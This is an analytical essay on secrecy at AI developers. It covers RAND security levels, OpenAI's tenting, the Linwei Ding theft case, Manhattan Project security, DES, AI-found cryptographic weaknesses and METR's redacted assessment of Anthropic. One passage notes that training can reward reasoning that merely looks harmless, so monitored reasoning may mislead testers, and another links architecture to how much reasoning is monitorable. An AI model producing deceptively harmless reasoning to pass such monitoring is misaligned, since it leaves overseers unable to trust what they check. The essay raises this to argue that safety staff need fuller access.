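| ISL2 | Sharing by need to know, encrypted devices, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Compartments with code names, access lists and confidentiality agreements; no personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour | A cleared researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first of its kind |
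| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, travel limits, searches on leaving, no outside AI coding assistants | Two people must approve, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it in a leak |
| ISL5 | Isolated buildings, one compartment per person, government-style clearance, possibly housing on site | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, so administrators pass on her request and two people hand over the summary on a disk |

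From ISL2 upwards, Chen gets roughly the same answer, but the recipe is much harder to steal. One stolen password is enough to get it at ISL1, whereas at ISL4 an attacker who controls every server her team uses still learns nothing about the recipe beyond the summary.

Compartmentalizing secrets can make leaks less likely or less damaging, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 employees know all of a company's secrets, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 63%. If only 30 people know, it falls to 3%. If the company instead divides its secrets among ten teams of 100, the chance of some leak is still 63%, but each leak reveals only a tenth of the total. The benefit is smaller against a spy, who will target the 30 people who know the secrets.

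Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have most of the first two levels in place, and compare ISL3 to normal practice in defence contracting. The top two levels would change how a company works, and the specialists disagreed about whether that was worthwhile. Those from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and radio shielding, which those from intelligence agencies mostly considered essential. Neither side denied the need for strong security or its cost, but they disagreed about how much the secrets are worth. Commercial value can justify ISL3, but a company probably wouldn't ask its researchers to live on site unless its leaders thought the research would decide something more important than market share.

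### Tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its version of compartmentalisation "information tenting". The Financial Times described the practice in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

OpenAI employees need clearance for each project. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that even senior staff can't see each other's work until someone formally "reads them in". The best-known tent, or restricted project, covered o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, code-named Strawberry. According to Design & Reuse, a trade site for chip designers, staff could discuss it in open offices only if they were sure their colleagues belonged to the project. That rule works only if staff can find out who is in the tent, but a list of members is also useful to a spy. At RAND's fifth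 security level, Chen can't see such a list.

OpenAI also keeps internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approves an internet connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The rule is mainly meant to protect model weights, but it also makes it harder for a researcher to send code home.

OpenAI had been tightening security since 2024 and sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The release explains the urgency better than it explains the use of tents, because the Strawberry tent was already in place and tents can't prevent distillation, the practice OpenAI accused DeepSeek of.

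That tent could protect only the method behind o1, and only for a while. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model about four months later. Even if DeepSeek learned nothing from inside OpenAI, the release had shown everyone that the approach worked.

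Some staff found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times, as quoted in Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. Someone who needed a single fact from a project had to join it or go without. RAND addresses this with the summary that Chen receives. A cleared person has to spend time writing it, but no one new enters the compartment. Maginative reports that OpenAI has since refined its system, though it is unclear how.

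Tenting uses project clearances like those in ISL3, and the offline systems resemble a measure that RAND places at ISL4. Ordinary trade secrecy is enough to explain both practices.

### Intruders, leavers and a dismissed researcher

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology, The New York Times reported in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to be a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public still doesn't know who the hacker was. An outsider could read much of what an employee could because the forum was open, and need-to-know sharing is meant to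 fix that weakness.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, wrote a memo that year calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" against theft by foreign states. He said on a podcast in June 2024 that he first shared the memo with colleagues and a few leaders, then sent it to some board members after a major security incident some weeks later. He said the company then gave him a formal warning, and that someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about Chinese espionage. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He also says the company told him that it fired him, instead of giving him another warning, because of the memo.

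OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's security concerns led to his dismissal and disputes his description of its security. It also says it dealt with the forum intrusion and told the board about it before he joined. If so, a different incident presumably prompted him to contact the board. Nothing public settles which account is right, and no court has tested either. Whatever the reason for his dismissal, colleagues could easily have concluded that warning the board was risky, and a company that wants to find its weak points needs staff who aren't afraid to report them.

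The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, who worked at Google as a software engineer from 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023. According to the original indictment, he pasted text from the files into the notes program on his work laptop, then converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them, so that Google's systems would not recognise them. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. They would have been more useful for building a data centre than for designing a model.

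That year a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of the company's documents mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge at Google to make it look as if he was in the office.

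A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison. That was above the recommended range of zero to six months, but it is not much of a deterrent to someone who thinks they could start a company with the files. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

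Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's lawyers argued that many of the documents had been open to a wide range of Google's employees and contractors. The jury did not accept this defence, but it is a fair criticism of Google's security. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shares its secrets too widely also risks losing in court.

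**xAI and OpenAI.** Disputes between American developers have so far ended less clearly. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying files about its Grok model before accepting a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor. The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging that it had hired xAI's staff to get its secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because it described the departing employees' conduct but very little of OpenAI's. The judge allowed xAI to amend it.

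### What Groves kept apart and Los Alamos put together

Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, restricted what workers knew much more than any AI developer has. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their jobs and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel from one site to another without Groves's permission, and only Groves knew about the whole project.

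Scientists resisted this, with partial success at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, accepted very tight controls on contact with the outside in exchange for free discussion inside. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, a page of its official history, describes the rules he had set by June 1943. Anyone whose work would benefit from a document could read it, and nobody regulated conversation. Scientists discussed technical problems at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained that it revealed too much of the overall project, and he and Oppenheimer compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at other sites, though Los Alamos needed both.

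Security at the perimeter was strict. Soldiers guarded the gates, censors read the mail, and residents could at first leave the area only in emergencies. People were less careful inside, where night patrols collected about thirty unlocked documents a week. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports that investigators across the whole project handled more than 1,500 cases of classified information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 suspected espionage cases. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental.

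The most damaging leaks were deliberate. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed account of the plutonium bomb, including a sketch with dimensions. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, and David Greenglass, a machinist, both passed on information about implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze the plutonium until it detonates. Hall's material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it let the Soviets check what Fuchs had told them. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) recounts that all three were at Los Alamos at the same time and none knew the others were spying.

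I think the evidence that Oppenheimer's openness let the spies in is weak. Fuchs worked in the Theoretical Division, which calculated how the bomb would behave, so he would have known the design under almost any rules. Greenglass, a technician, was not in the group that Groves's compromise admitted to the colloquium, but he still found information to pass on. Soviet intelligence also had sources on uranium enrichment and among physicists elsewhere in the project, where Groves's rules were stricter. Compartmentalization may have limited what each source could reveal, but it did not keep the sources out.

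Vetting did not find them either. Most were volunteers who acted out of political conviction, so checks for debts or bribes would have missed them. Fuchs described his double life as a "controlled schizophrenia", and his colleagues were astonished to learn of it, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. He confessed in January 1950, after codebreakers had read Soviet messages about him, and served nine years of a 14-year sentence. The FBI questioned Hall in the early 1950s, but he admitted nothing. The government dropped the case because a trial would have revealed that it could read Soviet messages.

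Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close. The Department of Energy's history says at least 12 to 18 months overall. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone, and the Federation of American Scientists mentions about two years for all the spies together. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was virtually a copy of the American one. Soviet scientists later acknowledged that the intelligence had saved them from following false leads, but said they still had to answer many questions themselves. Several historians think the pace depended more on how quickly the Soviet Union could find uranium and build reactors than on espionage.

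Secrecy also slowed the Soviet bomb project, because its leader, Igor Kurchatov, could not tell most of his colleagues that he was reading stolen papers. According to the historian David Holloway, quoted by the Carnegie Corporation (1995), Kurchatov suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars and let the physicists work them out independently. A Chinese developer with a stolen training recipe might have to do the same, especially if its staff publish papers and talk to friends abroad.

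A gain of 12 to 18 months would be very large in AI, about twice the average gap that Epoch AI estimates between American and Chinese developers. A stolen insight probably couldn't save that much time by itself, because many insights become common knowledge sooner than that. On the other hand, a developer that already has chips and engineers could try a stolen method within days, whereas the Soviets still had to build an industry before they could use what Fuchs told them.

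### What secrecy costs the people inside

The most obvious drawback is slower work. City AM reports that tenting frustrated some of OpenAI's teams and slowed collaboration, though nobody has published a measurement of the effect. Strict compartments may hinder AI research more than most fields, because improvements in data, training and model design affect each other. An employee can work from a summary only if its writer knows what she needs, and she may not know what to ask for.

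Restricting information can do more harm by causing bad decisions than by causing delays. *Security Classification of Information*, a study of the American system, gives the "missile gap" as an example. In the 1960 presidential election, the challenger claimed that the United States had fallen behind the Soviet Union in missiles. Secret surveillance flights had produced evidence against this, but the government could not reveal it. A developer's board could similarly misjudge its own company if its members aren't cleared for its most important projects.

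Restricting information within a company can hinder safety staff more than other employees. A tester who doesn't know how colleagues trained a model may misread the test results. For example, if the training rewarded the model for writing reasoning that looks harmless, harmless-looking reasoning is not good evidence that the model is safe. A tester who wasn't told about the training would have no reason to suspect this.

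Secrecy nearly caused a serious accident in the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in a 1975 lecture that workers at Oak Ridge, the plant that enriched uranium for the bomb, had not been told what the uranium was for. Emilio Segrè, a visiting colleague from Los Alamos, found them preparing to store enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and kept less than that in one place, but they did not know that far less is dangerous when it is dissolved in water. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain and told him to say that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless its staff knew how the material behaved. Feynman was a famous storyteller speaking three decades after the events, so some details may be exaggerated, but the problem was real and the plant changed its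 procedures.

A developer could avoid a repeat by clearing a small safety team for every project. RAND's ISL5 makes this difficult, since it confines people in the most sensitive compartments to one compartment each. The team's members would know more than almost anyone else in the company, which would make them the most valuable targets for bribery. I would still accept that risk, because the alternative is to let each project judge its own safety, and the people working on a project have the strongest reasons to want it to succeed.

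Secrecy also encourages suspicion by nationality. RAND's description of ISL5 restricts the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, for example Americans, with no routine access for foreign staff. This would exclude many of the people who do the work. The research group MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Governments can also impose such a rule at short notice, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June 2026.

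Nationality is a poor way to find spies, though there is some basis for worrying about pressure from China, which can threaten a researcher's family or offer money and a company. Hall and Greenglass were born in the United States. Army intelligence suspected Oppenheimer partly because people close to him had been communists, as National Geographic's *Oppenheimer* recounts, while Fuchs went unnoticed. The US Justice Department's China Initiative, begun in 2018, charged dozens of academics and professionals and later dropped some of the cases. The department closed it in 2022 amid criticism that it was biased, according to UPI's *Ex-GE employee sentenced for stealing trade secrets for China* (2023). A developer that treats its Chinese researchers as suspects may also drive them to work for the competitors it fears. Monitoring what everyone does with sensitive files is fairer, and it would have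 had a better chance of catching Ding, who was a lawful permanent resident of the United States by the time he started copying files.

### Secrets that change jobs

Even perfect compartmentalisation can't make employees forget what they know when they leave. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law forbids researchers to take documents or disclose specific secrets, but they may still use their general skill and experience. In AI research, it is hard to distinguish that experience from secrets. A researcher who has seen an approach fail at one company will avoid it at the next, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not even realise that what they know is secret.

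Much of the AI industry grew as people left one developer to start another. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Musk helped to found OpenAI before he started xAI. If 30 people know a training method and one in ten changes jobs each year, three people who know it leave each year, and some will probably join a rival. Dividing information into compartments can reduce how much each departing employee knows and delay the first damaging departure, but it will probably keep a method secret for months rather than years.

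Where the law allows it, a company can also pay departing employees not to join a competitor for a set period. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its staff in Britain under such agreements for up to a year, on full pay. Many training methods lose most of their value within a year. The agreements also keep skilled researchers idle, and some of those affected complained that a year away from AI research was long enough for their own knowledge to go out of date.

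## What is withheld from the public and the state

The public and the government usually learn only what a developer decides to tell them, while rivals also learn from researchers who leave to join them. A developer can withhold a model by not releasing it or by limiting who may use it. It can withhold a method, such as a training recipe, or a dangerous finding, such as a way to break common encryption. It can also withhold evidence about its own conduct, such as internal forecasts, test results and staff complaints. The company can call all of this security, but the secrecy protects different people in each case.

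| What the developer withholds | Whom secrecy can protect | Who may lose by it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | People whom its users might harm, and the developer's lead | Researchers and defenders who could have used it |
| A method | The developer, and its country if foreign rivals would copy it | Other researchers, and anyone trying to judge how fast the field is moving |
| A dangerous finding | Everyone who relies on what the finding would break, until they can replace it | The same people, if an attacker already knows |
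| Evidence about its conduct | The developer, and others only if the evidence also reveals a method or a finding | The public, investors and regulators |

### Models and methods

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page of passable prose, but released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It called the decision an experiment and said it was worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and complained that academics couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use. In August two master's students at Brown University published their own full-size copy, trained with about $50,000 of computing.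 So the delay kept a full-size model from the public for less than nine months. It did little harm, but the danger it was meant to guard against did not appear.

In 2020, OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and sold access to the model over the internet. It said this would pay for research and let it cut off abusive users. Both reasons were good, and from then on outsiders could not tell from a restricted release whether a company feared misuse or wanted revenue.

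OpenAI explained why it stopped publishing its methods. Its technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, and cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition mattered more than safety in that decision, though he expected that to change.

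Anthropic had stronger evidence of danger when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Those organisations found thousands of serious flaws, which suggests that the worry was justified. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

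Restricting Mythos also had drawbacks. The chosen companies could fix their software first, while everyone else had to wait. The announcement was good publicity for a company about to sell shares, and few outsiders could test the claim behind it. Huang's complaint about companies that work in secret and then call the result safe also applies to a company that calls the result dangerous. The people in the private forum got into Mythos on the day it was announced, while most customers waited about two months for a model of the same class. Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5, in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

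### Weaknesses in the internet's encryption

Much of the internet's encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to create but, as far as anyone knows, take far too long to solve. In the months before December 2026, researchers testing unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics.

The public learned in stages about discoveries by leading AI companies that affect some encryption now in use. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that the companies had disclosed these discoveries. A US official would not name the companies, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Some firms that run internet infrastructure already knew more. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive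 of Cloudflare, wrote that his company "were briefed on something" and that it was a big deal, but he couldn't give all the details.

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves in a joint statement. They wrote that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers and based on different mathematics. The companies had reported the weaknesses promptly to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Officials in the United States and elsewhere had been aiming for 2031.

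The companies did not disclose which encryption methods are weak, how an attack works, or exactly when they found it. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping others develop such attacks.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat", while its joint statement with two other agencies denied that they were an "immediate and widespread" one. The two descriptions are compatible because spies can copy encrypted messages today and read them once they have a method. A weakness that nobody can use until 2030 therefore matters far more for a medical record or an informant's identity than for a card payment made this week.

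There are good reasons to withhold the method until most systems have changed their encryption, but weaker reasons to withhold the dates. A date might reveal which unreleased model made the discovery, but it would hardly help an attacker. Without the dates, nobody outside can judge how quickly the companies and the government acted.

The announcement also revealed to anyone with a capable model that there are weaknesses to find. Two companies found them independently, so a third may too. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies seem to have continued. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar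 discoveries.

The government is not neutral when it learns of a weakness first. The NSA protects American communications but also breaks into foreign ones, so the agency best placed to assess a weakness may also want to use it. It has had to choose before between getting a weakness fixed and keeping it secret for its own use.

### What IBM and the NSA knew about DES

In the early 1970s the US government asked for a standard method of encrypting unclassified data, and IBM submitted the design that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. Each round passes pieces of the message through eight small tables, called S-boxes, that replace one group of bits with another. The government published the numbers in the tables but did not explain why those numbers were chosen.

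By 1974, IBM's team had discovered a powerful attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker gets the system to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences in the results that occur more often than they would by chance. Each pattern reveals a little about the secret key. The team chose the tables to resist this attack. By most accounts, the NSA already knew about it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM kept its design reasons secret after discussions with the agency. He said that disclosing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and weakened the United States' advantage over other countries.

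The secret lasted until about 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique, which they had discovered independently. DES resisted it well. Their best attack on DES needed about 140 trillion chosen blocks of text, or roughly a million gigabytes, while the simplest version of FEAL, a cipher that a Japanese telephone company had published in 1987, could be broken with eight chosen blocks.

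So the secrecy gave the United States about 16 years in which it could, at least in principle, read messages that other people had protected with weaker ciphers. How much it actually read is not public. The people who chose those ciphers, including some in allied countries and presumably some Americans, did not know their messages were vulnerable.

Secrecy also reduced public trust. Outsiders suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in the unexplained tables. They also objected that the 56-bit key was short enough for a rich government to find by trying every possibility. The Senate's intelligence committee investigated with access to classified material and published a short unclassified summary in 1978. It said that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, had helped indirectly with the tables, and had certified that the cipher was, to the best of its knowledge,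 free of mathematical weakness. Readers could not check these findings for themselves. The tables turned out to be sound, but the key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. Secrecy had made it hard for the public to tell the improvement in the tables from the weakness in the key.

The case for silence was stronger in the 1970s in one respect, because DES already resisted the attack being kept secret, so its users were safe from it whether or not they knew about it. In 2026 people are using the weak systems and won't replace them without a warning, which is probably why the government went public within months this time.

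### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

The best-known attempt by scientists to keep their own findings secret began after German chemists reported in January 1939 that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. If each splitting atom released enough new neutrons, a chain reaction could follow, perhaps making a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of chain reactions years earlier and assigned a patent on them to the British navy to keep it secret. In February he asked the leading French researcher, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, to consider withholding any results on neutrons.

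By the middle of March, Szilard and a second group at Columbia University led by Enrico Fermi had both detected the extra neutrons. They sent papers to *Physical Review* and asked it to delay publication. Joliot-Curie's team published the same finding in *Nature* on 18 March. Szilard's friends tried to persuade the French to hold back further papers, and British scientists were willing to join a ban, but Joliot-Curie refused, partly because American newspapers had already reported some of the work. On 22 April his team published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission. Within a week, two chemists in Hamburg had written to the German army about nuclear explosives, and officials had held a meeting on uranium in Berlin. By then the Columbia papers had also appeared, because there was no longer any point in delaying them.

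The plan failed because it needed every capable laboratory to agree. It worked better a year later, after war had changed people's minds. When Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and found that graphite could serve in a reactor, Szilard urged him to keep the result secret. Fermi objected angrily, then gave in. In June 1940 *Physical Review* still printed the discovery of element 93, a step on the way to plutonium, and the British protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee to which journal editors sent papers on uranium before publication. The journals recorded the date they received each paper so that physicists would not lose credit for being first. Several of these papers appeared in 1946.

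The graphite result may have been the most valuable of these secrets. In early 1941 Walther Bothe measured a less pure sample in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite would not work. The German project relied on heavy water from Norway instead, and Allied sabotage later cut off the supply. If Fermi had published, Bothe would probably have checked his sample again. Some historians doubt that this would have mattered, because German army scientists had seen evidence that impurities were to blame and thought pure graphite would cost too much.

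The halt in American publications on fission also attracted attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed it while looking through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

Researchers at AI companies work for a few employers that can forbid publication, an advantage Szilard lacked because he had to persuade independent professors one at a time. But Breit had a way to give authors credit later and could wait for the war to end, whereas nobody has said when the 2026 findings will be safe to publish. The two companies also reached their results separately, as Columbia and Paris did in 1939, which suggests that the findings may not stay secret for long, whatever the companies decide.

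### The redacted pages about Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference, which is public only because Anthropic let an outside evaluator read both versions.

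The evaluator was METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, staff surveys and figures for spending on AI agents, and arranged about 15 interviews. Anthropic refused a few requests that it considered too sensitive. METR did not try out the unreleased models or ask to.

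METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. In the public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that this included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress.

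METR's conclusions were not withheld. Most of its team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the speedup to AI. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score that rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who have only the benchmarks should therefore be much less sure than METR, which acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

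According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

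Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially valuable and would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that METR was worried about. This argument is reasonable, because if a company finds that AI helps most with one kind of experiment, a rival that learns this knows where to spend its money.

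Redactions caused less trouble in earlier reviews. METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions to a report on sabotage by its models were justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that there were no important redactions beyond those noted in the text. Those reviews assessed whether models might misbehave, and a company can usually provide evidence on that without explaining how it trains them. The November assessment covered how fast the company's research was going, and the best evidence for that comes close to revealing its training methods. If AI does more of the research each year, this conflict will come up more often, and it will concern the pace of research, the question that matters most to outsiders.

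### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Anthropic lets a few outsiders see more than it publishes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. The company gives evaluators what it calls "employee-like access" so that they can examine this information and publish their reasoning about the risks. This arrangement is separate from the assessment that METR published in November, which began earlier.

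Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of three tiers investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons.

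Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that intellectual property was a central dispute, since the same information can be valuable to a rival and relevant to a model's risks. Mowshowitz praises both companies for promising employee-like access, but he thinks that for this reason the promise has not been fully kept.

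A model's architecture, for example, is among the most valuable things a developer knows, but it also affects how much of the model's reasoning appears in text that people can monitor. Evaluators who can't see the architecture may have to take the company's word about this monitoring, which is one of its main safety measures.

The small number of evaluators is another limit. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Banks also don't choose their examiners, whereas Anthropic picks its own evaluators and can stop inviting them, which gives an evaluator some reason to soften criticism. METR does not seem to have done so thus far. In May 2026 it publicly concluded that an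 earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and badly framed, and Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards.

### What staff may say

Employees can reveal misconduct that evaluators don't think to ask about, unless they have signed away the right. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around AGI, left without signing and expected to give up about 85% of his family's net worth.

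Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company the power to cancel equity. Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the agreements, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual. In July whistleblowers complained to the US securities regulator that other OpenAI contracts had illegally discouraged staff from speaking to the authorities.

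OpenAI's ban on criticism by former employees protected only its reputation, because separate confidentiality agreements already covered its technical secrets. This is the clearest case among AI developers of secrecy with no security purpose. Anthropic had used milder terms. McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had banned criticism, though never with loss of equity as the penalty. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

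In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal. They asked companies to allow anonymous reports to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

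California's SB 53 now meets part of that request. It bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state, federal authorities or a manager who can act on it, even if nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law does not give the same protection to researchers in other departments or to staff who go to a newspaper. It is also unclear whether it would cover a warning like Aschenbrenner's, which was about the theft of secrets rather than a dangerous model.

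### Whether security shields a company from scrutiny

Critics can argue that a company that hides its methods from spies will find it convenient to hide its mistakes too, and that outsiders can't tell which it is doing. In 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* called transparency the only viable check on AI companies in the absence of binding regulation. It noted that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety tests, and that OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Security is unlikely to explain the delay or the missing report, because both companies published such reports for other models.

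OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum, which also supports the critics' case. The hacker already had the forum's contents, so secrecy about the break-in did not protect that information.

Anthropic's treatment of METR fits the argument less well. Anthropic left in the finding that its public report understated the acceleration, which a company trying mainly to avoid embarrassment would have removed. Anthropic says it removed detail about causes, and METR's description partly matches. But Anthropic alone decided what would help a rival, and METR recorded the company's reasons without endorsing them.

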